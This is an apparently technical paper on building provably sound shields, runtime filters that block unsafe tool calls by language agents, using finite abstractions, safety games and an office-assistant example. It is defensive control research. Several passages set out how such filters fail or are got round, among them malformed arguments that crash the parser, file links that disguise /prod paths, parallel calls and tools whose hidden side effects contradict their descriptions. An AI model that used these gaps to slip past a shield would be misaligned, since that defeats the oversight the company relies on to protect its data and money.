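# Finite Abstraction of Language-Agent Actions for Shield Synthesis

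## Shields, alphabets and tool calls

A shield is a filter between an agent and its environment. It checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a given rule or make a later violation unavoidable. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule, written in a formal language, and a rough model of how the environment can respond. The result is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as the agent acts and the environment responds. Each state lists the allowed actions.

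Language agents are programs in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, for instance to read a file or send an email. Training can make the model less likely to misuse its tools, but it cannot guarantee that misuse never happens, because the model's output is probabilistic, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out. This is the main reason to want a filter outside the model.

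The classical way of computing a shield starts from a finite list of possible actions, which a language agent does not have. Finite abstraction is an attempt to supply one by sorting the endless variety of tool calls into finitely many classes and giving each class a letter. The set of letters is the alphabet. The abstraction map, written α, assigns a letter to each proposed call, given the history so far, and the shield then works on the letters. Soundness is the question of whether a shield that is safe for the letters is also safe for the real calls, and it depends on how α groups the calls.

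### Tool calls and their schemas

A tool call is one action of the agent: the name of a tool together with concrete values for its arguments. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, describes each tool by a unique name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool expects. The schema follows JSON Schema, a notation for the permitted shape of structured data. For a tool that deletes files it could look like this:

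```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
  "required": ["path"]
}
```

A program can check a call against this schema. The call delete_file(7) fails because 7 is not a string, while delete_file("/tmp/old.log"), delete_file("/prod/orders.db") and delete_file("banana") all pass. The schema defines what makes a call well formed but doesn't specify which files matter.

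A single string argument makes the set of calls infinite, because a path such as "/a" can always be lengthened to "/aa", "/aaa" and so on. Ray (2026) makes the same point more generally in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of runtime filters for tool-using agents. Ray defines an action as a pair (σ, d), where σ is one of finitely many action types and d is a tuple of data values. The set of actions is infinite whenever the set of possible data values is.

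A schema can limit the length of a string, since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol allows any keyword of the JSON Schema 2020-12 standard, including the one for maximum string length. But a path of exactly 100 characters drawn from 64 symbols can still take about 4 × 10^180 values. The resulting alphabet is finite but far too large for an algorithm that has to consider its letters one at a time.

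The environment's responses also need a finite set of labels before anyone can compute a shield, because a file can contain any text and a user can answer a question in any words.

### The office assistant and its four rules

A small example can carry most of the theory. An office assistant works for one employee of a company and has five tools:

- read_file(path) returns the contents of a file.
- delete_file(path) removes a file for good.
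- ask_user(question) puts a question to the employee and returns the answer.
- send_email(to, body) sends a message.
- transfer(to, amount) pays money to a payee.

The company wants the assistant to keep four rules:

- R1: no deletion under /prod, the folder of live business data, before the user confirms.
- R2: no email outside the company after the assistant has read a confidential file.
- R3: at most 1,000 a day in total to any one payee.
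- R4: no personal data in email to outsiders.

The set-up is close to one that Ray uses. An email and payments assistant must not send personal data to unapproved recipients, must stay within a daily cap for each recipient, and must send nothing more once the user has revoked access.

### How a rule becomes a shield

A run of the agent is a sequence of steps, and a rule divides the possible sequences into allowed and forbidden ones. Write L for the set of allowed infinite sequences. A bad prefix is a finite sequence w that no continuation can repair:

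w v ∉ L for every infinite continuation v.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) takes this definition from Kupferman and Vardi. If the assistant reads a confidential salary file and then emails somebody outside the company, those two steps are a bad prefix for R2, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can unsend the email.

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in this way after finitely many steps:

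for every x ∉ L there is an n such that x₁x₂…xₙ is a bad prefix of L.

All four rules of the office assistant are safety properties. "Every payment eventually gets a confirmation" is not, because the missing confirmations could still follow any finite record of payments. It is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Ray uses this rule to show the limits of filters. A filter has to decide before an irreversible payment goes out. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come; if it blocks the payment, it has interfered with a run that might have been compliant. Ray proves that a filter that decides in advance and leaves compliant runs alone can enforce only safety properties.

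To compute with a rule one has to write it down exactly, and the usual notation is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic: X means "at the next step", G means "at every step from now on", and p W q ("p weak until q") means that p holds until q happens, and forever if q never happens. With suitable names for the events, R2 becomes

G (read_confidential → G ¬email_outside).

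In words, if the assistant reads a confidential file at any step, it sends no external email from that step on. R1 can be written with the weak until operator as ¬delete_prod W confirmed. Under this formula, a single confirmation allows deletions in /prod for the rest of the session. A stricter company might want a new confirmation for each file, and then the formula would have to include the file's name.

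The next step turns the formula into a safety automaton, a diagram with finitely many states, some of them marked safe. Each state has one outgoing arrow for every letter, so a sequence of letters traces a path through the diagram. The sequence obeys the rule if the path visits only safe states. Three states are enough for R2: nothing confidential read yet, something confidential read, and rule broken. Every LTL formula that expresses a safety property can be translated this way, but the automaton can be very large. Alechina and Logan's university lecture on the method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, gives its size as double exponential in the size of the formula.

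Runtime enforcement predates the term "shield". Schneider proposed in 2000 to monitor a program and halt it at the first violation, and Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005 monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Neither approach suits a circuit, which must output a signal at every clock tick. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues therefore built a component, the shield, that reads the circuit's output and corrects it immediately. They set two requirements that the field still uses. Correctness means that the circuit and the shield together always satisfy the rule. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

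Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red before green changes from one road to the other. A table of forbidden outputs can express the first two requirements. It can't express the third, because green for the farm road is allowed after red for both roads but forbidden immediately after green for the highway. So the automaton has one state for each situation that can matter later (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state for any violation of the rules.

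Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The work appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, and its construction is the one that the rest of the theory builds on. Besides the automaton for the rule it uses a second automaton that describes, coarsely, how the environment can respond to each action. Combining the two gives a safety game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent's side picks an action, and the agent's side loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game, by a standard algorithm, yields the winning region Win, the set of positions from which the agent's side can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield follows directly. In position g, after observation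 l, its list of permitted actions is

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ Win },

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that action a leads to.

Solving the game takes future steps into account, which a simple check of the rule does not. Alshiekh and colleagues shield the controller of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to reduce wear. The game for this system has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit is not written in the rule but follows from the worst case, in which three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres.

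The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the play as won for the shield and guarantees nothing from then on. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. For a language agent, it makes the model of what each tool can return part of the safety argument.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions beforehand, or it can inspect the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) reviews both approaches, along with probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can be kept below a threshold. A shield for tool calls can also simply block the call. Ray models a blocked call as an action without external effect, which can never complete a bad prefix.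 The tank has no action that is always safe in this way, since leaving the valve as it is can also cause an overflow.

### Five tool names are not enough

The tank controller has two actions, open and close. The water level is continuous, but the automaton for the rule distinguishes only whether it is below 1, from 1 to 99, or above 99. The classical method can therefore reduce an infinite environment to a finite number of cases, but it assumes that the list of actions is already finite. Not every shield needs this assumption. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) deals with continuous states and actions for robots. However, motor commands are numbers and so have a natural order, which the body of an email lacks.

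*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies shields to language agents. It translates a company manual, such as one for booking business trips, into LTL and compiles it into a finite game. The solved game marks which tools are unsafe at each point, and a separate solver checks the arguments while the agent runs. Checking arguments separately keeps the game small, but rules about the order of calls sometimes depend on the arguments. In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before it books, and a check for Toronto to Chicago must not unlock a booking for Toronto to Montreal. *MENTOR* therefore attaches the route to the events that the formulas mention.

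The office assistant has the same problem if its alphabet has just five letters, one for each tool. delete_file("/tmp/old.log") and delete_file("/prod/orders.db") are then the same letter, so until the user confirms, the shield must either block both, which stops the assistant from deleting temporary files, or allow both, which violates R1. The alphabet has to distinguish paths under /prod from all other paths, and a user's yes from any other answer.

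The text of a call is not enough to check R2. The path "/finance/q3.xlsx" doesn't show whether the file is confidential, which depends on its label or contents. Checking R2 also requires classifying the recipient's address as inside or outside the company. The same email can be harmless before the assistant opens a file and forbidden afterward.

R3 requires arithmetic and keeping track of payees. The agent may transfer 600 to Anna and another 600 to Ben on the same day, but a second transfer of 600 to Anna that day breaks the rule. Classifying the second transfer therefore requires knowing the payee and amount of the first, and there is no upper limit on the number of payees. The shield also needs a trusted clock to tell one day from the next.

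R4 depends on what a text means. A home address typed into an email is personal data, but the company's head office address in the same format is not. Ray treats "contains personal data" as a predicate that only a fallible judge can evaluate, unlike a payment cap, which a program can check exactly. The review by Könighofer and colleagues gives a parallel from robotics, which Alechina and Logan repeat in their lecture: a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that the vision system has recognised the object correctly.

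## What a sound abstraction must satisfy

Solving the safety game guarantees that the game never reaches an unsafe state as long as the agent plays only permitted letters. The company needs the same guarantee for tool calls, because they affect real files and real money. The guarantee extends to tool calls if the abstraction satisfies four conditions.

### Four conditions

A history h lists every call executed so far in a run, in order, with its response. If call c runs after h and returns response o, the new history is h·c·o. An error message or a timeout also counts as a response, because an email can go out even if the confirmation never arrives.

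A finite table can't hold every possible history, so the shield keeps a summary, using a map φ that sends each history to one of finitely many abstract states. For R2, the three states of the safety automaton are enough. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds φ from a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access or whether an irreversible call has already run. Ten such facts give at most 2^10 = 1,024 abstract states, however long the transcript grows.

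The abstract model then lists, for each abstract state z and letter a, the set Post(z, a) of abstract states that can come next. Unsafe is the set of states that stand for a broken rule. The conditions are:

- C1: for every history h and every proposed call c, α(h, c) is defined before c runs.
- C2: for every reachable history h, every call c and every possible response o, φ(h·c·o) ∈ Post(φ(h), α(h, c)).
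- C3: if h breaks the rule, then φ(h) ∈ Unsafe.
- C4: if the shield permits α(h, c), the tool executes c itself, directly after h.

C1 requires every call, even a garbled one, to get a letter in time to stop the call. C2 requires the model's list of next states to include every state that can actually come next. C3 requires that the summary never hide a violation. C4 requires that neither the call nor the situation in which it runs change between the check and the execution. Here, a history "breaks the rule" if it is a bad prefix.

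### The proof

A shield assigns to each abstract state z a list Permit(z) of letters. It wins the abstract game if there is a set Win of abstract states such that

- the starting state φ(h₀) is in Win,
- no unsafe state is in Win,
- Post(z, a) ⊆ Win for every z in Win and every a in Permit(z).

Induction on the number of executed calls shows that φ(h) ∈ Win for every history h that can arise behind such a shield.

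At the start no call has run, and φ(h₀) is in Win by assumption. Now suppose that φ(h) is in Win and the agent proposes a call c. By C1 the call has a letter a = α(h, c). If a is not in Permit(φ(h)), the shield blocks the call and the history stays as it is. If a is in the list, C4 ensures that the tool executes exactly c after h. Whatever response o comes back, C2 gives

φ(h·c·o) ∈ Post(φ(h), a) ⊆ Win,

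which completes the induction. Since Win contains no unsafe state, C3 implies that no history behind the shield breaks the rule. This covers endless runs too, because any violation of a safety property shows up in some finite history.

The argument requires no assumptions about the language model, so it still holds if the model is careless, if an attacker takes it over by planting instructions in a file, or if another model replaces it. Baheri and Wei rely on the same fact to certify a filter once for every controller that respects it, but their guarantee concerns probabilities and needs a further assumption about how well the abstract state predicts the next one.

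The proof assumes that a blocked call changes nothing. Ray makes the same assumption and lists what it leaves out, including delays, retries and updates to the agent's memory. These can influence what the agent proposes next, but the proof still holds because it covers every proposal. If blocking has a side effect in the outside world, however, the model has to treat blocking as an action and list its consequences. For example, a blocked email might still leave a draft in a folder that outsiders can open. The model also has to include changes that no call causes, such as the start of a new day under R3.

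### What fails when a condition is missing

Suppose C1 fails for malformed calls. The agent proposes delete_file with a list, ["/prod/orders.db"], where the schema expects a string. The shield's parser crashes without producing a letter, and the surrounding program runs the call because no verdict blocked it. The tool accepts the list, unpacks it, and deletes the database before the user has confirmed the deletion. A catch-all letter for every call the parser cannot read or classify fixes this. Its successors include an unsafe state, so no winning shield permits it.

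C1 also rules out some alphabets because it requires the shield to choose the letter before c runs. If only a file's contents show whether it is confidential, the alphabet cannot include the letter read_confidential, because the shield would have to read the file to choose it. The alphabet needs a plain letter "read" with two possible successors, and after the response φ records which one occurred.

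An example for C2 is the letter "email to a company address". In the model, its only successor after a confidential file has been read is "something confidential read", so the shield permits it. But one of the company's mailing lists includes a supplier. The assistant mails the salary table to that list, and the response shows delivery to the supplier. This breaks R2, and φ correctly maps the history to an unsafe state, but the model did not list that state as a possible successor, so the game was solved without accounting for it.

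Baheri and Wei therefore note that adding a successor that never occurs only loosens the guarantee, whereas omitting one that can occur destroys it. They tested this in a file-system sandbox with a hazard that had never appeared in the logs. A baseline that treated the logged frequencies as accurate certified the system as safe, and then failed. Their own filter, which starts from a list of everything a call could return, remained sound.

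C3 fails when the summary φ omits too much. Suppose φ records only whether the last file read was confidential. The assistant reads the salary table, then the canteen menu, then emails an outsider. After it reads the menu, the abstract state is "last file harmless", and the email doesn't change that. Every step matches the model, so C2 holds, but the real run breaks R2 while the abstract game never reaches an unsafe state.

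C4 can fail even with perfect maps. Suppose the assistant calls send_email("Anna", ...) and the shield looks up Anna in the staff directory and permits the call. The mail program may then use its own address book and send the email to an Anna who works for a supplier. Parallel calls cause a less obvious breach. If the model proposes to read the salary table and email an outsider in the same turn, a shield that checks both calls against the current history permits both, but the history has changed by the time the email goes out. The shield has to check calls one at a time, or check each one again just before it runs.

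### Why every call behind a letter must be safe

C2 must hold for every call c because a shield that permits a letter permits all the calls that share it, and the language model then picks one of them. R1 therefore needs separate letters for deletions under /prod and deletions elsewhere.

In ordinary control the requirement is weaker. There the abstract plan might be "move left", and the controller itself chooses the motor command that carries it out. One good command is enough. Written side by side, permitting the letter a after history h requires:

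- where the controller chooses: there is a call c with α(h, c) = a such that every response leads to a safe state;
- where the language model chooses: for every call c with α(h, c) = a, every response leads to a safe state.

Computer scientists can compare a detailed system with a simpler one using simulation, a concept that goes back to Robin Milner's 1971 paper *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation between Programs*. Simulation can be described as a game on two systems. An antagonist takes any step in the first system, and a protagonist must answer with a step in the second that leads to a state with the same observable facts. If the protagonist can keep answering forever, the second system simulates the first.

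Plain simulation treats all steps alike, no matter who chooses them. A shield controls some choices and faces others as an adversary, and it needs a relation that keeps the two apart. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, defined one, called alternating simulation, by splitting each round into four steps. Applied to a shield, a round looks like this:

1. The antagonist chooses a list of permitted letters in the abstract game.
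2. The protagonist chooses a list of permitted letters for the real system.
3. The antagonist chooses a real call that the list allows, and a real response to it.
4. The protagonist has to find a matching successor in the abstract game.

Under C1 to C4 the protagonist always succeeds. It copies the list in step 2 and answers with φ(h·c·o) in step 4, which C2 guarantees is an available successor. C3 ensures that the abstract state is unsafe if the real history breaks the rule. This is the direction of matching that matters for safety, though the original definition requires full agreement on the observable facts. The shield can therefore enforce in reality whatever it can enforce in the abstract game. The language model's choice of call is part of the antagonist's move in step 3.

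Placing that choice on the controller's side would give a relation that is too weak, and control engineers have met a similar difficulty. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) studies controllers that see only an abstract state. In one example, states 2 and 3 of the real system share an abstract state, but the system can leave state 2 only under input 1 and state 3 only under input 0. Alternating simulation holds because each real state has some input that works, yet a controller that cannot tell the two states apart cannot know which input to choose.

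Their remedy is a stricter relation, feedback refinement. It requires the same input in both systems, and it requires the abstract model to list every abstract state that can correspond to a real successor. For the common case in which a map H assigns one abstract state to each real state, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) writes the central condition as

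H(δ_a(x, u)) ⊆ δ_b(H(x), u),

where δ_a gives the real successors of state x under input u and δ_b the abstract ones. To apply this to a language agent, read the input u as "permit letter a" and let the real successors include the outcome of every call behind that letter. The formula then becomes C2.

Reissig and colleagues proved that if the relation holds, every behaviour of the real system under the abstract controller also appears in the abstract model. They also proved that the relation must hold if this is to be true for every controller that could be computed on the abstraction. C2 is therefore close to the weakest condition one can require of a general-purpose abstraction, although a particular shield may still enforce a particular rule when C2 fails. Their relation also requires every input available in the abstract model to be available in the real system, which keeps a controller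 from getting stuck. A shield for tool calls doesn't need this requirement, because a letter that no call currently carries cannot cause harm.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same pattern for rules that must hold with at least a given probability. It computes the shield on a finite abstraction, deploys it on the original system, and uses the abstraction map to prove the shield is sound there.

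Alur and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for checking alternating simulation between two finite systems, and *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012) later sped up the check by reducing it to games on graphs. A language agent has infinitely many histories, so neither algorithm applies directly, and someone has to argue for C2 from what the tools do.

### Soundness and precision

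A sound abstraction can still be useless. For example, an abstraction could give every call the same letter a and have only two abstract states, "fine" and "broken", both of which are possible successors of "fine". It meets all four conditions, but the only winning shield permits no calls, because any call might lead to "broken". The office assistant stays safe but can't open a file. Baheri and Wei prove a similar result for their filters. The filter that permits only a handover to a human, which they call "safe and useless", meets any risk limit.

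An abstraction also needs to be precise, so that the shield makes few spurious blocks, which are blocks of safe calls whose letter also covers unsafe ones. Ideally, the shield never blocks or alters a call in a run that obeys the rule, a property Ray calls transparency. An engineer can give up some precision, but not soundness, to get a smaller game.

R2 shows how such a trade works. If the company can't reliably tell confidential files from others, the model can treat every file as confidential. The assistant can still read files and write to colleagues, and it can write to outsiders until it reads a file. But it can't look up opening hours in a file and then send them to a customer. This abstraction is sound, but it restricts the assistant heavily.

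Adding successors to the model also preserves safety, but it can make the shield more restrictive. If Post′ lists everything that Post lists and more, any shield that wins against Post′ also wins against Post, because Post(z, a) ⊆ Post′(z, a) ⊆ Win. The shield may permit fewer letters under Post′, but never more. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this restriction in their water-tank example, where the shield must treat a failure state as reachable because the abstraction allows it, even though the water level might stay constant for a step.

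### When two histories may share a state

C2 and C3 permit a lot of merging as long as the model allows for the worst case. An exact abstraction merges only what makes no difference to the rule. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, give a precise definition. Let V(h) be the set of continuations after h that can still be part of a valid run. A map φ is validity-preserving if

φ(h) = φ(h′) implies V(h) = V(h′).

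Two histories may share a state only if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. Under R2, reading the canteen menu once can share a state with reading it twice, but not with reading the salary table, because an email to an outsider is valid after the menu and forbidden after the salary table. Two histories that differ in this way are called a distinguishing pair. A shield that merged them would permit the same letters after both, so it would either block the email spuriously after the menu or allow a violation after the salary table. Exactness can require many states. Under R3, for example, payments of 500 and 600 to Anna need separate states because another 450 is allowed only after the 500.

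Checking the definition directly would mean comparing whole sets of continuations. Shihab and colleagues therefore offer a condition that looks one step ahead. It assumes a finite set of actions, a limit on the length of a run, and tools whose outcome is determined by the state and the action. For any two histories h and h′ in the same abstract state z:

- either both runs have ended or neither has;
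- if both have ended, both are valid or both are invalid;
- if neither has ended, each action a leads from both histories to the same abstract state F(z, a).

This is a form of bisimulation, in which each history can match every step of the other. C2 requires only that the next abstract state be on a list, whereas here both histories must have the same next abstract state.

The condition implies that φ is validity-preserving. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left, which the abstract state must record. If two histories h and h′ have the same abstract state and no steps left, both runs have ended with the same verdict, so the same continuations are valid after both. If they have d > 0 steps left, any first action a takes both to the same abstract state with d − 1 steps left. By the induction hypothesis, the same continuations are valid from there, so a continuation that begins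 with a is valid after h exactly when it is valid after h′.

The coarsest map of this kind gives two histories the same state whenever V(h) = V(h′). For a finite problem, a program can find this map by partition refinement. The program first groups histories with the same verdict and the same number of steps left into classes. It then splits any class in which the same action leads from different histories to different classes, and repeats this until no class needs splitting.

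*Stateful CARS* samples runs from a language model's own distribution, restricted to the valid ones. Once it has proved that a continuation can't lead to a valid run from abstract state z, it excludes that continuation whenever z recurs. Shihab and colleagues report that this was no faster than the closest existing method in a fair comparison, but their tests show what happens when a map merges the wrong histories.

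One test used a customer-service task in which a refund requires a login, a look at the record and a check that the customer owns the order. The coarsest exact map for this task has 21 classes, and the map the researchers wrote by hand had 197. A third map had 133 classes, but the extra classes did not make up for ignoring the result of the ownership check, which led the program to exclude every valid run.

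A second test checked maps exhaustively on a small set of tools. Each call specified one of three entities and one of two ranges of amounts. A read tool revealed whether an entity was eligible, and a change was legal only for an entity the agent had seen to be eligible, and only up to a cap. The test covered all 1,300 histories reachable in at most six steps across eight hidden worlds. The last column shows how often a careless method, which excludes a continuation as soon as it is dead in the current world, wrongly excluded one.

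| Map | Abstract states | Wrong exclusions by the careless method |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,300 | 0 of 1,052 |
| Hand-written | 122 | 16 of 1,052 |
| Ignores the observation | 51 | 16 of 1,052 |
| Coarsest sound map | 72 | not reported |

A conservative method excludes a continuation only if it is dead for every history in the class. It excluded no valid run under any of the maps tested, even the hand-written map, which fails the one-step condition. That map's failures occur before the agent has observed anything, when the hidden worlds still look alike, and the conservative method excludes nothing at that stage. The check covered only one small set of tools, and Shihab and colleagues say that enumeration would not scale to an unbounded set.

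"Sound" means opposite things for the sampler in this work and for a shield. The sampler must never exclude a valid run, but overlooking a dead end only wastes time, because a final check rejects invalid runs. A shield must never let an invalid run through, and it becomes less useful when it excludes valid ones. In both cases the safe course is to act only on what holds for every member of a class. A validity-preserving map removes the conflict, because all members of a class then have the same future.

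Wrong exclusions also have an exact price in the sampler. Let E be the set of excluded runs. The distance between the distribution the sampler should produce and the one it does produce is

TV( P(· | valid), P(· | valid and not in E) ) = P(E | valid).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The equation holds because the excluded runs lose a total probability of P(E | valid), and the remaining valid runs gain the same total. The distance is half the sum of these two amounts, so it equals P(E | valid). If a map wrongly excludes runs that make up a tenth of the valid probability, the output is off by exactly 0.1.

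This equation does not carry over to a shield that checks one call at a time, because such a shield distorts the distribution even if it makes no spurious blocks. Shihab and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts with a or b with equal probability. After a, it continues with x or y, also with equal probability, and only a followed by x is invalid. One-third of valid runs should therefore start with a. A step-by-step filter allows a, so half of its runs start with a, and it then forces y. In the refund task, the best step-by-step filter blocked every doomed action and no valid run, but its output was still at a distance of 0.742 from the correct distribution.

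## Finding out what each tool does

Condition C2 requires the model to list every abstract state that can follow a call. An engineer therefore has to know what each tool does, and can learn little of this from the tool's name and schema. The work starts with an effect table with one row per tool.

### A row for delete_file

A row records what the tool reads, what it writes or deletes, what it sends and to whom, whether anyone can undo the effect, which responses can come back, and what happens later or in other systems. For delete_file, a first draft based on the name alone leaves out most of this:

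| Entry | First draft | Completed row |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | nothing | the folders and links along the path |
| Writes or deletes | the file named in the path | whatever the path leads to; for a folder, everything in it |
| Sends | nothing | the deletion, to every synchronised copy |
| Can be undone | no | no |
| Responses | "deleted" | "deleted"; an error, with none, some or all of the files gone; no reply |
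| Later or elsewhere | nothing | any job that waits for the file to disappear |

A link is a file system entry that points to another file or directory. Suppose /tmp/current is a link to /prod. The operating system follows the link, so delete_file("/tmp/current/orders.db") removes /prod/orders.db even though the path starts with /tmp. If α depends only on the text of the path, it maps this call to the letter "delete outside /prod". To satisfy C2, the engineer must then list a violation of R1 among that letter's successors, so the shield has to block every deletion until the user confirms.

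α can avoid this by resolving the links before it assigns a letter, provided that nobody can change a link between the check and the deletion, as C4 requires. Alternatively, the engineer can rewrite the tool to refuse any path that contains a link.

A call can also fail halfway. Suppose the path leads to a folder of 100 files, and the tool deletes 40 of them, reaches one it has no permission to remove, and returns an error. Under the Model Context Protocol, this error arrives as a tool result with isError set to true, and the protocol does not require the message to include how much the tool had already done. If φ counts a deletion only when the response is "deleted", it records no deletion even though 40 business files are gone, which violates C3. The safe entry treats every error and timeout as a possible deletion.

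Sometimes a call's arguments don't show what it affects. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol abolished sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep information between calls should now return a handle, a string that the agent passes back later. For example, a mail server could return the handle "d-17" for a draft, then send the draft when the agent calls send_draft("d-17"). The recipient appears only in the call that created the draft, so the row for send_draft has to refer back to that call.

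Delayed effects matter for R3. If the bank carries out weekend orders on Monday, two transfers of 600 to Anna, one ordered on Sunday and one on Monday, both leave the account on Monday. The company has to decide whether the day of the order or the day of the payment counts, and the row for transfer has to record the delay.

### Which mistakes are unsafe

Let E be the set of effects a tool can have and T the set of effects in its row. C2 requires E ⊆ T. As with the model's successors, an extra effect only reduces precision, but a missing one can make the shield permit a violation.

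Longer rows are not always safer, though, because some entries, such as "asks the user first" and "can be undone", describe limits on a tool. For these entries, the dangerous mistake is adding one wrongly. In general, an error is unsafe if it makes the tool look more limited than it is.

Even people disagree about what can be undone. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles approval for destructive tools, human annotators checked the labels of 60 tools. They disagreed about destructiveness in five cases, all involving actions they considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Renaming it back restores the name but doesn't repair a job that failed in the meantime, so the safe choice in doubtful cases is to record that the action cannot be undone.

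### How often descriptions and code disagree

The usual starting point for a row is the provider's documentation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how far one can rely on it. They call a tool inconsistent if

F_claim ≠ F_act or E_act ⊄ E_claim,

where F stands for the tool's main function and E for its side effects, each as described and as coded. The second half has the same asymmetry as C2, since a description may list too many side effects but not too few.

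The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, a program collected the main function, the helper functions up to three calls deep and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared this code with the tool's description. It found inconsistencies in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description (11.2%). These tools came from 775 servers, 35% of the total. 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

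To check the method, the researchers examined 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases, and report that the method catches 97.5% of inconsistencies. That figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of flagged and cleared tools, but in the full set cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of the 15,123 cleared tools are inconsistent, as in the sample, the method missed roughly 380 and caught only about 83% of inconsistencies, and the true rate of inconsistency is closer to 13%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five missed cases.

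Only some of these inconsistencies endanger a shield. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the tool does. If a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones, the agent only wastes a call. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, and these are unsafe. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's machine but uploaded them to an external service. An office assistant with this tool could send a confidential file outside the company without calling send_email.

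A tool description is also unsafe if it lists a safeguard that the code lacks. According to its description, one trading tool required the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. A row copied from that description would have let the shield rely on a confirmation that never took place.

Many tool descriptions contain little information. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 65% of the descriptions covered only the basic function, while 7% included anything about security. Input schemas are better. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema error in 2,766 tools. Output schemas would help with the responses entry, but only 234 of the 1,856 tools in the first study had one.

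### Hints from the provider

A provider can also attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. On its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them and the values that apply when a hint is missing:

| Hint | Question | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | yes |
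| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with an open set of outside parties? | yes |

The default values describe the worst case, so a missing hint only reduces precision. A false hint is more serious, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The July 2026 specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the Model Context Protocol's official C# documentation, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

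Most tools provide little information through hints anyway. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the hints on 98,291 tools in the official registry in July 2026. Providers had set destructiveHint on 65.8% of the tools, but the hint has no meaning on a tool marked read-only. Excluding read-only tools left 12.9% where the hint applied, and 3.1% where it marked the tool as destructive. In the random sample from the registry, 58.8% of tools had no hints at all. The census did not involve calling the tools, so it does not show how many of the hints are true.

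Even a true hint can be too coarse for a shield. delete_file has the same destructiveHint value whether it deletes from /tmp or /prod. A provider could also honestly mark send_email as non-destructive because it only adds a message to an inbox, but nobody can take the message back.

An untrusted hint is still useful if it can only make a row stricter. A "destructive" hint then adds an effect to the row, while a "read-only" hint removes nothing. If the provider lied, the worst result is that the shield blocks an action unnecessarily.

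### Contracts and ToolGate

A more exact way to describe a tool is a contract of the form {P} t {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. It means that if the precondition P holds before t runs, and t finishes, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For delete_file, Q might be that nothing has changed except the file the path leads to. A proof that the contract holds for every possible run, including runs that end in an error, gives the engineer the kind of guarantee that C2 needs.

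Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply contracts to language agents, but they check the postcondition at runtime instead of proving it. ToolGate keeps a record S of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. A step works as follows:

1. ToolGate checks whether S satisfies the precondition P_t of tool t. If not, it skips the tool.
2. The system fills in the arguments, and the tool runs and returns a result r.
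3. ToolGate checks whether r is well formed and satisfies the postcondition Q_t(S, r).
4. If r passes, the new record is Update_t(S, r). If it fails, ToolGate discards r and the record remains S.

In one of ToolGate's examples, the agent asks for the weather in New York. The contract requires the temperature, condition and humidity, but the first service omits the humidity. ToolGate discards that result and tries a second service, whose result satisfies the contract.

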